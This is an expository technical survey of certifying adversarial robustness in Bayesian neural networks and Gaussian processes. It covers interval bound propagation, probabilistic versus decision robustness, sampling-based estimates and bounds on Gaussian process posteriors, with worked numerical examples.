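# Certifying the adversarial robustness of Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes

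## Bayesian predictors, adversarial inputs and certificates

Adversarial robustness certification tries to prove that, for a given model and input, no change to the input within a stated limit can push the output outside an acceptable range. Most certification methods are for ordinary neural networks, which have fixed weights and return one output per input. Bayesian neural networks (BNNs) and Gaussian processes (GPs) instead return a distribution over outputs, because they keep many candidate functions, each weighted by its agreement with the data and with prior assumptions. This distribution is useful in settings such as aircraft collision avoidance or medical diagnosis, where users need to know when a prediction rests on little data. It also complicates certification, since a small change to the input may push the outputs of some candidate functions outside the acceptable range but not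 those of others.

### Adversarial examples and specifications

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a model give a wrong or dangerous answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, 2021) traces the concern to Szegedy and colleagues, who found an adversarial example for nearly every image they gave to a leading classifier. The usual way to look for one is an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that increases the model's error and brings it back whenever it leaves the permitted range.

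A successful attack proves that a model is not robust, because it produces a counterexample, but a failed attack does not prove that the model is robust. For example, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten eight on which 200 PGD steps and ten random restarts failed to fool a small network, although exhaustive search found a permitted perturbation that made the network classify the image as a two.

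A certificate therefore requires an exact statement of what must hold. Researchers write this statement as a specification (T, S), where T is a set of inputs and S is a set of acceptable outputs. A network with fixed weights satisfies the specification if it maps every input in T into S.

*Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) trains an image classifier to tell speed-limit signs from warning signs. For one photograph of a 50 km/h sign, T is the set of images whose colour values are all within 2/255 of the original, or two steps on the usual 256-level scale. S is the set of outputs that rank the speed-limit class highest. Each image has 2,352 colour values, so T contains up to 5^2352 distinct images (about 10^1644), too many to check one by one.

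In a regression example, a network might predict a steering angle from a camera image. T could cover small changes in lighting, and S could be all angles within two degrees of the correct one. In both cases linear inequalities describe S, as most verifiers require. The choice of T is partly a convention. Wicker concedes that a box of this kind leaves out many images that a person would regard as the same, and a certificate covers nothing outside T.

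### Bayesian neural networks

Training an ordinary network means finding one good vector of weights w. A BNN starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over weight vectors that the modeller picks before seeing any data, usually a wide Gaussian on each weight separately. The training data D enter through the likelihood p(D | w), the probability of the observed labels if the weights were w. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior:

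p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

To predict the output y at a new input x, the model averages over the posterior, and the result is the predictive distribution:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Most applications need a single answer, which in Bayesian decision theory is the one with the smallest expected loss. If every misclassification has the same loss, this is the class with the largest averaged probability. For squared error, the usual loss in regression, it is the predictive mean.

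The averaged answer can differ from the answer most of the networks give. Suppose a posterior puts equal weight on three networks, which assign "speed limit" the probabilities 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1. The average is 0.43, so the BNN answers "warning sign" although two of the networks favour "speed limit". The robustness of the individual networks (probabilistic robustness) is therefore a separate property from the robustness of the averaged answer (decision robustness).

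There is some reason to expect BNNs to resist attack better than ordinary networks. Wicker and colleagues cite a theorem that BNNs are immune to gradient-based attacks, given infinite data, infinitely wide networks and perfect training. No real BNN meets those conditions, and the theorem gives no bound for any particular one. Wicker's thesis also reports attacks that caused BNNs with approximate posteriors to make confident mistakes, so a BNN's high confidence in a prediction does not prove that the prediction is robust.

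### Approximating the posterior

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a neural network of useful size, because normalising it requires integrating a highly non-linear function over all the weights. Most work on certification uses one of two approximations.

Variational inference (VI) replaces the posterior with the member q of a simple family that lies closest to it. The family usually consists of independent Gaussians, one per weight, so training tunes a mean and a variance for each weight. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It contains the unknown posterior, but minimising it is equivalent to maximising a quantity that does not:

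E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q(w) ‖ p(w))

The first term grows as networks drawn from q fit the data better, and the second penalises distance from the prior. VI needs little computation and remains standard in robustness research. For example, *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) used it for every BNN in its experiments, on the MNIST handwritten digits and two small regression datasets. More computation does not eliminate VI's error, because a Gaussian has only one peak and cannot match the many peaks that a neural network's posterior typically has.

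Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) does not assume that the posterior has a particular shape. It simulates a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior density, and records the particle's positions as weight vectors. This produces a finite list of networks, whose distribution approaches the true posterior as the number of steps goes to infinity. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that nobody can know for sure when HMC has taken enough steps.

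In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on modern networks at about the largest scale tried by then. They used 512 of Google's machine-learning chips, and a single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data. When they compared independent chains, about 91% of the predicted probabilities on the CIFAR-10 image dataset and 98% on a set of film reviews met the usual convergence threshold. However, some individual weights differed so much between chains that the chains were clearly sampling different distributions over weights. These results suggest that HMC describes a BNN's predictions much better than its weights.

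In practice, "the posterior" in a certificate means one of these approximations. A proof about a VI posterior does not necessarily hold for the exact posterior, and two approximations trained on the same data may receive quite different certificates. This is less of a problem for safety, since people deploy the approximation rather than the exact posterior.

### Gaussian processes

A GP puts a distribution directly on functions, without using weights, and the function values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A mean function and a kernel k(x, x′) determine the GP. The mean is zero in the formulas below, and the kernel gives the covariance between the function values at x and x′. With the common squared-exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2), function values at nearby inputs are strongly correlated, and the correlation decreases with distance.

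In regression, the posterior is again a GP and has exact formulas. Let y hold the N training outputs, σ² the variance of the noise on them, K the N × N matrix of kernel values between training inputs, and k(x) the vector of kernel values between x and the training inputs. The posterior mean m and variance v at x are

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x)

Suppose the only training point has output 1 at input 0, and the noise variance is 0.1. At x = 0 the posterior mean is 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91 and the posterior variance is 1 − 1/1.1 ≈ 0.09. At x = 2 the kernel value drops to 0.135, so the mean is 0.12 and the variance is 0.98, almost back to the prior variance of 1. Under squared-error loss, the model predicts the posterior mean m(x).

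Classification takes one more step, which *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail. The GP describes a latent (hidden) function, and a squashing function turns its value into a probability. With two classes, the squashing function is the logistic sigmoid or the probit function Φ, the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal. With more classes, it is usually a softmax. Because class labels are not Gaussian observations, the latent posterior is not Gaussian, and standard techniques such as the Laplace approximation and expectation propagation fit a Gaussian to it. The predicted probability is the average of the squashed value over that Gaussian.

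For the probit function, the average has a closed form, Φ(m(x)/√(1 + v(x))). A latent mean of 1 gives a probability of 0.84 when the variance is 0 and 0.69 when the variance is 3. An attacker can lower the model's confidence by moving the input to where the mean is closer to 0 or the variance is larger.

Fully connected BNNs converge to GPs as their layers grow infinitely wide. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) used this link to study networks on MNIST in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes*. In a follow-up on BNNs, *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that the method is only approximate for networks of finite width and that its error cannot be calculated. Wicker adds that GPs tend to be more robust than BNNs, so certifying the GP in place of the network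 could hide real faults.

### Sound bounds, and intervals through a fixed network

A lower bound on a quantity is sound if a proof guarantees, with no probability of error, that the true value is never below it. A sound bound is more useful the closer it is to the true value. Zero, for example, is a sound lower bound on any probability but gives no information about it.

A sound verifier certifies only specifications that hold, and a complete one certifies every specification that holds. Some verifiers for networks with fixed weights are both sound and complete, but in the worst case they search exhaustively. Faster methods are incomplete, so when they fail to certify an input, the input may be vulnerable or the bound may be too loose.

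Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest of the fast methods. It encloses the input in an interval for each coordinate and pushes the intervals through the network layer by layer. For a layer with weight matrix W and bias b, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ and radius r, and compute

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r

The absolute values are needed because a negative weight swaps the upper and lower ends of the interval. An increasing activation function, such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), only has to be applied to the two ends.

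Consider the network f(x) = ReLU(w₂ · ReLU(w₁ · x)) with w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5. Let T be the interval [0.8, 1.2] and let S be the set of outputs that are at most 1.

1. The input has centre 1 and radius 0.2.
2. After multiplication by w₁ the centre is 1.5 and the radius 0.3, giving [1.2, 1.8]. ReLU leaves this unchanged.
3. After multiplication by w₂ the centre is 0.75 and the radius 0.15, giving [0.6, 0.9]. ReLU again changes nothing.

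Every output is at most 0.9, so the specification holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in T. Checking this takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. The bound is exact here because each quantity enters the calculation only once. If two hidden neurons both copy x and the output subtracts one from the other, the true output is always 0, but IBP returns [−0.4, 0.4] because the intervals do not record that both neurons depend on the same x. Linear bound propagation (LBP) uses linear functions of the input as bounds, so the two copies would cancel, but it is slower.

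### What changes when the weights vary

The calculation above relied on w₁ and w₂ being constants, which made each layer linear in its input before the ReLU. In a BNN the weights are unknowns too, so the first layer contains the product of two unknowns, w₁x, and the second multiplies the result by a third, w₂.

Exact verifiers based on mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) translate a ReLU network into linear constraints plus on/off variables. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) explain in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* that these verifiers fail for BNNs because uncertain weights turn the linear constraints into polynomials.

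Their illustration uses the same two-weight network, with the input fixed at 1 and independent standard normal weights. An output is safe if it is at most 1. Even with no uncertainty about the input, the border between safe and unsafe weights is the hyperbola w₂ = 1/w₁, which no finite set of linear constraints reproduces. In two dimensions one can still integrate over the safe side, which holds about 95% of the probability. In a network with thousands of weights, nobody can work out the border. Even deciding whether one given weight vector is safe is an NP-complete problem, a kind for which no efficient general algorithm is known.

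Small uncertainties in the weights and input also compound. Let w₁ range over [1.3, 1.7] and w₂ over [0.3, 0.7], with x in [0.8, 1.2] as before. The output then ranges from 0.3 × 1.3 × 0.8 ≈ 0.31 to 0.7 × 1.7 × 1.2 ≈ 1.43. The network with w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 0.5 satisfies the specification, but some networks with other weights in these ranges violate it.

A verifier for fixed weights can still be used by drawing many weight vectors from the posterior, verifying the network that each one defines and counting the successes, as Cardelli and colleagues did in 2019. This gives a statistical guarantee, which holds only with a chosen confidence such as 99%. An HMC posterior is a finite list of networks, so a verifier can check every one. A VI posterior spreads its probability over infinitely many networks, so a sound bound has to handle whole regions of weights at once. Versions of IBP and LBP that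 take intervals of weights as well as inputs do this. GPs have no weights to enclose, so a sound method must instead bound m(x) and v(x), both non-linear in x, over all of T.

### Where the work came from

Much of this research began in Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford, which applied ideas from the verification of probabilistic systems to Bayesian models. Kwiatkowska, Luca Cardelli, Luca Laurenti and Andrea Patanè started with the 2018 paper on GPs. GP regression was a natural start because its posterior can be computed exactly. Matthew Wicker and Nicola Paoletti joined them in 2019 for the statistical method for BNNs.

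A year later, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced estimates subject to sampling error with sound lower bounds computed over boxes of weights. Wicker's doctoral thesis and the full GP framework by Patanè and colleagues followed in 2021. The 2023 paper added upper bounds and guarantees for the averaged decision. The largest network it certified had 471,000 parameters, far fewer than the models in everyday use in 2026. In 2024, Ben Batten, Mehran Hosseini and Alessio Lomuscio also used weight boxes and obtained bounds up to 40% tighter.

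## Choosing which guarantee to certify

The robustness of a BNN's individual networks is separate from the robustness of its averaged prediction, so anyone certifying a BNN has to choose which one to certify.

### Two definitions of robustness

Wicker and colleagues defined both properties in 2023 for the same specification (T, S). Write f^w for the network with weights w. Probabilistic robustness is the posterior probability that a sampled network satisfies the specification:

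P_safe(T, S) = Prob over w ~ p(w | D) of [ f^w(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T ]

This is a number between 0 and 1, and a BNN is robust with probability at least η if P_safe ≥ η. Decision robustness is a yes-or-no property. If ŷ(x) is the BNN's decision at input x, it holds when

ŷ(x) ∈ S for all x ∈ T

A classifier's decision is robust if the averaged probability of the correct class stays above that of every other class throughout T. A lower bound above 0.5 on the correct class's averaged probability over T proves this for any number of classes.

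This example shows how one of the two properties can hold without the other. Let T contain a photograph of a speed-limit sign and one altered copy, and let the posterior consist of five equally weighted networks. The only classes are "speed limit" and "warning sign", and the table gives the probability of "speed limit" under two such posteriors, A and B.

| Posterior and image | Networks 1–3 (each) | Networks 4–5 (each) | Average | Decision |
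|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.81 | speed limit |
| A, altered | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.73 | speed limit |
| B, original | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 | speed limit |
| B, altered | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.35 | warning sign |

P_safe is 0.6 for both posteriors, since only networks 4 and 5 change their answer. Posterior A is still decision-robust, because those two networks are only narrowly wrong and the other three are confident. In posterior B, the three robust networks barely favour the correct class, so the two confident mistakes outweigh them. This can happen even when P_safe is 0.99. If 99% of the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.501 and the rest give it 0, the average is 0.496.

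A high P_safe does protect the averaged decision if S also requires confidence. Suppose S contains only outputs that give the correct class a probability above a. Networks that satisfy this specification give the correct class more than a, and the others give it at least 0, so the averaged probability is at least a × P_safe everywhere in T. If 80% of the posterior gives "speed limit" more than 0.7 throughout T, the average never falls below 0.56. Wicker and colleagues stated this inequality in 2020 for network outputs in general, but their proof uses Markov's inequality, which requires nonnegative quantities. The result is therefore safe to use for class probabilities but not for raw scores.

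### One input at a time or all inputs at once

In the definition of P_safe, "for all x" stands inside the probability. Moving it outside gives a different and weaker quantity, the lowest probability of a safe output at any single input. The same 2020 paper proves that

P_safe(T, S) ≤ inf over x ∈ T of Prob( f^w(x) ∈ S )

A network that is safe on all of T is also safe at each input in T, so the networks that are safe at any one input include all those counted in P_safe.

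The gap can be arbitrarily close to 1. Suppose there are two equally likely networks and two inputs, and network 1 fails only at the first input and network 2 only at the second. Half of the posterior is safe at each input, so the right-hand side is 0.5, but no network is safe at both, so P_safe is 0. With ten equally likely networks that each fail at a different one of ten inputs, the pointwise probability of safety is 0.9 at every input and P_safe is still 0. The averaged decision can be correct at every input even when P_safe is 0. If each of the two networks gives the correct class probability 0.4 where it fails and 0.9 where it does not, the average is 0.65 at both inputs.

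The relevant probability depends on what the attacker knows. In the two-network example, an attacker who has to choose an input before the system draws a network succeeds half the time, while one who knows which network the system drew always succeeds. The pointwise probability therefore suits a system that draws a fresh, secret network for every query, and P_safe suits one that keeps the same network.

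Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, chose the pointwise form. They studied neural processes, networks that turn a few observed points and a random Gaussian vector into a predicted function. For each input in a given set, they required the output to satisfy a linear constraint with high probability over the random vector. They argued that requiring the constraint to hold for every value of the vector would be pointless, since extreme values are possible and can produce meaningless outputs. Their proof gives a stronger guarantee than their definition requires. It bounds the worst output over the whole input set by a quantity that depends only on the random vector, so the same failure probability holds for all the inputs at once.

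### Matching the guarantee to the use

Suppose a device has time to run only one network, so the manufacturer draws one from the posterior and installs it. P_safe is then the probability that this device is safe on T, and the averaged decision is irrelevant because the device never computes it. If a thousand devices each receive their own draw and P_safe is 0.98, about twenty of them will be vulnerable on T.

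Decision robustness is the relevant property for a system that averages many networks before it answers. It guarantees that the decision is stable, but not that it is good. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, give the example of a car with an obstacle straight ahead. The posterior may put equal weight on swerving left and right. Under squared-error loss, the decision is the mean angle, which steers the car into the obstacle, and this decision may be very robust.

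A user may also want the model to stay uncertain on inputs that belong to none of its classes. Here S contains the probability vectors in which no class exceeds some limit τ. This requirement makes most sense for the averaged prediction, because a BNN's uncertainty often comes from disagreement between its networks. If two networks assign probability 1 to opposite classes, their average is 0.5 for each class. The BNN's prediction is then uncertain, as it should be, but P_safe for this S would be 0.

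Wicker and colleagues (2023) tested such certificates by showing a digit classifier 1,000 pictures of clothing, with τ set to 0.4. On average, the bounds guaranteed that no change of up to 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) could produce a confident answer, but at 0.10 they guaranteed nothing. For the two-class traffic-sign network, with τ at 0.55 and changes of up to 2/255 permitted, they certified uncertainty on 398 of 400 images of random noise, eight of ten nonsense signs and nine of ten foreign traffic signs. That network classified only 72% of ordinary test images correctly, so some of its uncertainty may not be specific to unfamiliar inputs.

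### Setting the thresholds

Using P_safe to make a yes-or-no decision requires a threshold, which no theorem determines. The natural starting point is the harm a bad draw would cause. In the example of the thousand devices, a threshold of 0.98 means accepting about twenty vulnerable ones, which may be tolerable if the devices sort photos but not if they control brakes.

For airborne collision avoidance, Wicker and colleagues divided the input space into 1.8 million cells and bounded P_safe in each. They called a cell safe if the lower bound was above 0.98 and unsafe if the upper bound was below 0.05. About 74% of the cells were safe, 21% unsafe and 6% undecided. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, and they attributed the 18-point difference between accuracy and the share of safe cells to decisions that were correct but not robust. Part of that difference may instead come from undecided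 cells.

With two thresholds this far apart, a cell can be undecided either because the bounds are loose or because P_safe lies between the thresholds. If exactly half of the networks are safe, for example, the cell stays undecided however tight the bounds are. On two industrial regression tasks, the same researchers avoided this ambiguity by using a single threshold of 0.7. They searched for the largest input change at which P_safe was provably above 0.7 and the smallest at which it was provably below. For a dataset on the strength of concrete, these were typically about 0.03 and 0.06, and the gap between them measures how loose the bounds are. A threshold of 0.7 allows nearly a third of the posterior to fail, which is reasonable for comparing models but lax for deploying a single network drawn from the posterior.

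The uncertainty threshold τ must be at least 1/k, because the largest of k class probabilities is never below 1/k. With ten digit classes, τ = 0.4 is well above the minimum of 0.1. With two traffic-sign classes, τ = 0.55 allows only average probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. A fixed τ is therefore much stricter when there are fewer classes.

### Estimating the share of robust networks by sampling

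Cardelli and colleagues (2019) drew networks from the posterior and verified each one. Each check is an independent trial that succeeds with probability P_safe.

The number of draws follows from a concentration bound, which limits how far the observed share is likely to be from the true one. Hoeffding's inequality (Cardelli and colleagues call the same formula a Chernoff bound) guarantees an error of at most θ, except with probability γ, if

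n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

For an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence, this is ln(200)/0.005 ≈ 1,060 networks. An error of 0.01 needs about 26,500, because the count grows with the inverse square of the error. Raising the confidence adds far fewer networks, and 99.9% at an error of 0.05 takes only 1,521. The count does not depend on the number of weights, which is the method's main advantage for large networks.

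Hoeffding's count is larger than necessary when P_safe is near 0 or 1, because the outcomes vary little. To show with 99% confidence that P_safe is at least 0.98, 228 networks suffice if all of them pass, since the chance of 228 passes in a row would be below 0.98^228 ≈ 0.01 if P_safe were lower. Cardelli and colleagues therefore compute a confidence interval for P_safe after each draw and use it to calculate how many draws Massart's sharper bound requires. They stop once they reach that number or the Hoeffding count, whichever is smaller. In their experiments, which use an error of 0.075 and 92.5% confidence, the Hoeffding count is 292, but at most 181 draws are needed if the interval lies entirely above 0.9.

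An ordinary confidence interval can lose its stated coverage if someone checks the results after every draw and stops at a convenient moment. Fixing the number of draws in advance avoids this. Denoodt and Hess (2026), in *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously. On 1,000 CIFAR-100 images, their rule for naming the most likely class used 48.6 draws on average and agreed with a 1,000-sample reference on 99.8% of images. A fixed budget needed 136 draws per image for the same agreement. Their guarantee covers the averaged prediction at a single input, not over a set T, so it controls sampling error but gives no protection against an attacker.

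Sampling can be extended to the averaged decision over T. For each sampled network, a verifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's probability over T, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of these bounds. The result is a valid lower bound on the averaged probability over T, at the chosen confidence, because the minimum of an average is at least the average of the minima. The bound can be pessimistic, as in the two-network example above, where it is 0.4 although the averaged probability never falls below 0.65.

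### What the sampling experiments found

Cardelli and colleagues measured a slightly different property from P_safe. They estimated the probability that some input in T moves a network's class probabilities by more than δ from its own output on the original image. A consistently wrong network counts as robust under this measure. They also defined a variant that draws a class label from the predicted probabilities, so a network that is unsure between classes counts as unsafe.

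In one set of experiments they trained BNNs with 512 hidden neurons to tell ones from sevens, and checked each drawn network by computing its output range over T. This method scales poorly, so T covered only a small patch of each image. The estimated share of robust networks depended strongly on how they had approximated the posterior. With HMC and VI it declined smoothly as they enlarged T. With Monte Carlo dropout, which creates networks by switching off weights at random, it dropped abruptly from 1 to 0. The three kinds of BNN had similar accuracy, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed this difference.

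The experiments on whole images used gradient-based attacks instead of the verifier. They covered 50 MNIST digits, at about two minutes per image, and a convolutional traffic-sign network with 4.3 million weights. HMC gave the most robust traffic-sign networks, in some cases with lower accuracy. These results estimate the probability that the attack fails, which is at least as large as P_safe, so they are not certificates.

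*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) still makes this substitution. It uses both of the 2019 measures to compare priors on a breast-cancer dataset, and checks 100 sampled networks with a one-step gradient attack. A hundred independent draws estimate a probability only to within about 0.16 at 99% confidence, and the weak attack biases the estimate towards robustness, which more draws would not correct. The results can help to rank priors but do not guarantee the robustness of any of them.

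Michelmore and colleagues applied the same sampling bound to a car steered by a BNN in the CARLA driving simulator. They estimated the probability that the car stays within safety limits for a whole run and, as the car drove, the probability that a sampled network agrees with the BNN's chosen steering angle to within a tolerance. If the second probability fell below 0.7, the car slowed down and alerted the driver, and below 0.6 it braked and handed over control. They chose these thresholds after seeing how uncertainty rose near the obstacle in earlier runs. Higher thresholds would be safer but would interrupt the driver more often.

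In unfamiliar conditions, the warnings raised the estimated probability of avoiding a parked car from 0.00 to 0.90, with an error margin of 0.05. In familiar conditions, the car was safe in every run and never signalled the driver to take over. On a roundabout, the estimated safety of a controller trained with dropout in clear weather fell from 0.87 to 0.58 when the tests included rain. Both estimates can be statistically correct for the mix of weather in their own simulations, but neither covers a worst-case change to the camera image.

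### Smoothing the predictor instead

Randomized smoothing avoids checking networks one by one. It averages the outputs for many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, and this average changes only gradually as the input moves. For a model with several distinct plausible outputs, averaging creates the same problem as in the swerving car example. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, therefore group the noisy outputs into clusters, discard the outliers in each cluster and average the rest. The smoothed predictor returns one of these averages at random, with probability proportional to the cluster's size.

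For every input change of Euclidean length at most r, their theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed predictor's output lands in a stated union of boxes, one for each cluster the certificate includes. The proof starts from the probability p that a noisy output falls in a box at the original input. After a shift of length r, this probability is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If p is 0.9 and r is half of σ, the shifted probability is at least 0.78. Because p is estimated from samples, the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence.

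The guarantee is pointwise, because the input is changed before the random draws are made. It therefore does not bound P_safe or cover an attacker who knows the draws. It also applies only to the smoothed predictor. A BNN fits the paper's definition of a stochastic predictor, but the experiments used a normalizing flow (a network that turns simple random noise into a complicated distribution) and a reinforcement-learning policy for a quadrotor.

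In the displayed test flight, the smoothed policy crashed in 10 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for the original policy and 41 for the older smoothing method. The certificate covers the controller's output at each step, though, not the whole flight. Image-sized inputs are harder. Covering changes of 2/255 in each of a traffic sign's 2,352 colour values would require an r of about 0.38, and the noise would have to grow with r.

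### Sound bounds or samples

Wicker and colleagues argue that bounds with a probability of error may not be good enough in safety-critical uses, and Dvijotham and colleagues likewise reject Monte Carlo estimates as a basis for rigorous guarantees. Sound bounds always hold, but they can be far below the true value. In 2024, Batten and colleagues obtained bounds up to 40% tighter without making the networks any safer, so the earlier bounds must have been too low by that much.

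The failure probability by itself is a weak objection to sampling. At an error tolerance of 0.05, reducing it from 1% to one in a billion takes 4,284 networks instead of 1,060. The same calculation applies to many estimates at once. At 99% confidence for each image, about ten of a thousand estimates could be wrong. Making the estimates for all 1.8 million collision-avoidance cells correct together with 99% confidence would take 3,941 networks. Most of the computation would go into verification, since each network would need a run in every cell.

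A more serious limit of sampling is its resolution. To show that fewer than one network in a million is unsafe, an auditor would need about 4.6 million draws without a failure. Sampling also assumes independent draws, and successive HMC samples are not independent. A verifier can instead check every network in a finite list of HMC samples.

The quality of the check on each network often matters more than the number of draws. When a complete verifier is too slow, a fast sound verifier underestimates P_safe because it rejects some robust networks, while an attack overestimates it. Running both on the same draws brackets the true value, up to sampling error. Suppose that among 1,060 networks the verifier proves 900 robust, the attack breaks 100, and 60 remain undecided. With 99% confidence, P_safe is then between about 0.80 and 0.96, including a margin of 0.05 on each side for sampling error.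 More draws would narrow that margin, but only a better verifier or a stronger attack could resolve the 60 undecided networks.

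## Certifying a Gaussian process

Sound bounds for a GP are derived from the formulas for its posterior mean and variance. The sampling methods for BNNs do not apply directly, because a computer can evaluate a function drawn from a GP at only finitely many inputs. As with BNNs, a certificate can cover either the functions drawn from the posterior or the decision, which in regression is the posterior mean.

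Consider a GP with the kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), noise variance 0.1 and two observations, both equal to 1, at x = 0 and x = 2. Its posterior mean is

m(x) = 0.81 × [exp(−x²/2) + exp(−(x − 2)²/2)]

On the interval T = [0.5, 1], the mean rises only from 0.977 to 0.982, while the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Drawn functions vary much more than the mean. The difference between a drawn function's values at 0.75 and 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.16, so the function is at least 0.05 lower at 0.5 than at 0.75 with probability 0.39. A certificate that the mean changes by less than 0.05 on T is therefore correct, but it would mislead someone who uses a single drawn function.

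### How far a drawn function can move

Cardelli and colleagues bounded the movement of drawn functions in their 2018 paper. Let z be a function drawn from the posterior and x* the original input. They bound the probability of a drop larger than δ anywhere in T:

φ = Prob[ z(x*) − z(x) > δ for some x ∈ T ]

The quantity 1 − φ is the GP counterpart of P_safe, but it measures safety relative to the function's own value at x*. Exact formulas for the maximum of a GP over a region exist only in a few special cases, so the proof combines two classical inequalities.

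1. The difference z(x*) − z(x) consists of a mean, which is at most some number M on T, and a random part with mean zero. A drop larger than δ therefore requires the random part to exceed δ − M somewhere in T.
2. Let E be the expected largest value of the random part over T, and ξ its largest variance. For any u above E, the Borell–TIS inequality limits the probability that the largest value exceeds u to at most exp(−(u − E)²/(2ξ)).
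3. Dudley's entropy integral bounds E. It measures the distance between two inputs by the standard deviation of the difference between the function's values there. If N(r) balls of radius r cover T under this distance, and R is half the largest distance within T, then E ≤ 12 ∫₀ᴿ √(ln N(r)) dr.

For a cube with side D in d dimensions, N(r) is at most (1 + √d·K·D/r)^d, where K limits how fast the new distance grows with the ordinary one. The result is

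φ ≤ exp(−η²/(2ξ)), where η = δ − M − 12 ∫₀ᴿ √(ln N(r)) dr

This holds only if η is positive. For a GP with several outputs, the paper divides the tolerance equally among them and adds up the bounds, with a factor of 2 because each output can increase or decrease.

The paper's supplement limits the largest distance within T to 2ξ, but the triangle inequality gives 2√ξ. The correct value is larger whenever ξ is below 1, so an implementation that copies the printed formula can give a bound on φ that is too low.

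The theorem can be very loose. In the example, with x* = 0.75, ξ is 0.026, K is 1 and the Dudley term is about 2.9, so the theorem gives no bound for tolerances below 2.9, almost three times the prior standard deviation of the function. The true probability of a drop larger than 0.5 is only about 0.001, but the theorem does not give a bound that small until δ reaches about 3.5. Much of the slack comes from the constant 12. The covering argument also does not use the fact that a function this smooth is almost a straight line on such a short interval.

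Cardelli and colleagues call their bounds tight. They tested them on a regression problem with two inputs and 128 training points, where T was a square extending 0.1 in each direction around a chosen point and δ ranged from 0 to 0.2. For comparison, they drew 10,000 functions and evaluated each at 2,025 grid points. The bounds were closer to the sampled estimates at a point where the GP was confident and its mean nearly flat than at one where it was uncertain and its mean steep. Sampling on a grid underestimates φ, since a function can drop between grid points. The main reason for wanting an analytic bound is that a sufficiently fine grid would be impossible to compute for images.

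Their MNIST experiment used the GP that corresponds to an infinitely wide ReLU network. With class labels as regression targets, this GP reached 95% accuracy from 2,000 training images. They changed one small patch of an image at a time, choosing the patches with SIFT, a standard algorithm for finding distinctive image regions. Across 14 patches in three images, raising the permitted change per pixel from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly doubled the bound for some patches and barely changed it for others. SIFT's distinctiveness rating for a patch did not predict its robustness. These are upper bounds, so some of the variation may reflect looseness.

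They also computed the ratio of the highest posterior variance near each image to the variance at the image itself. This ratio rose with the number of training images and fell as they added layers to the corresponding network. A defence that rejects inputs with unusually high variance may therefore work less well for deeper models, although the evidence comes from three images.

### Bounding the posterior mean and variance

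The theorem above requires bounds on the posterior mean and variance over T. Certifying the decision requires bounds on the mean and, sometimes in classification, the variance. For regression, Patanè and colleagues call a GP δ-robust at x* if m(x) stays within δ of m(x*) for every x in T. The mean is a weighted sum of kernel values, m(x) = Σ tᵢ k(x, xᵢ), where the weights t = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y do not depend on x.

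The simplest approach is to bound each kernel value separately. In the example, k(x, 0) lies between 0.607 and 0.882 on T, and k(x, 2) lies between 0.325 and 0.607. Both weights are 0.81, so the mean must lie in [0.754, 1.205]. This interval is almost a hundred times as wide as the true range because the first kernel value is largest at x = 0.5 and the second at x = 1, so no single input maximizes both.

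Cardelli and colleagues introduced a better approach, which Patanè and colleagues extended to a wide class of kernels. It bounds each kernel value by linear functions of a simpler quantity, so the terms still depend on the same x when they are added up. For the squared-exponential kernel that quantity is sᵢ = (x − xᵢ)²/2, and the kernel value is exp(−sᵢ). This function is convex, so every tangent lies below it, and a chord lies above it between its two ends. For the observation at 0, s runs from 0.125 to 0.5, and

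0.960 − 0.732s ≤ exp(−s) ≤ 0.974 − 0.736s

where the left side is the tangent at the midpoint. For the observation at 2, the same construction gives 0.804 − 0.444s and 0.832 − 0.451s. The lower bound on the mean uses the lower line for each positive weight and the upper line for each negative one. Because s is quadratic in x, the sum is a parabola, and its exact minimum over T is easy to find. With several inputs there is one parabola per input, and each can be minimised separately.

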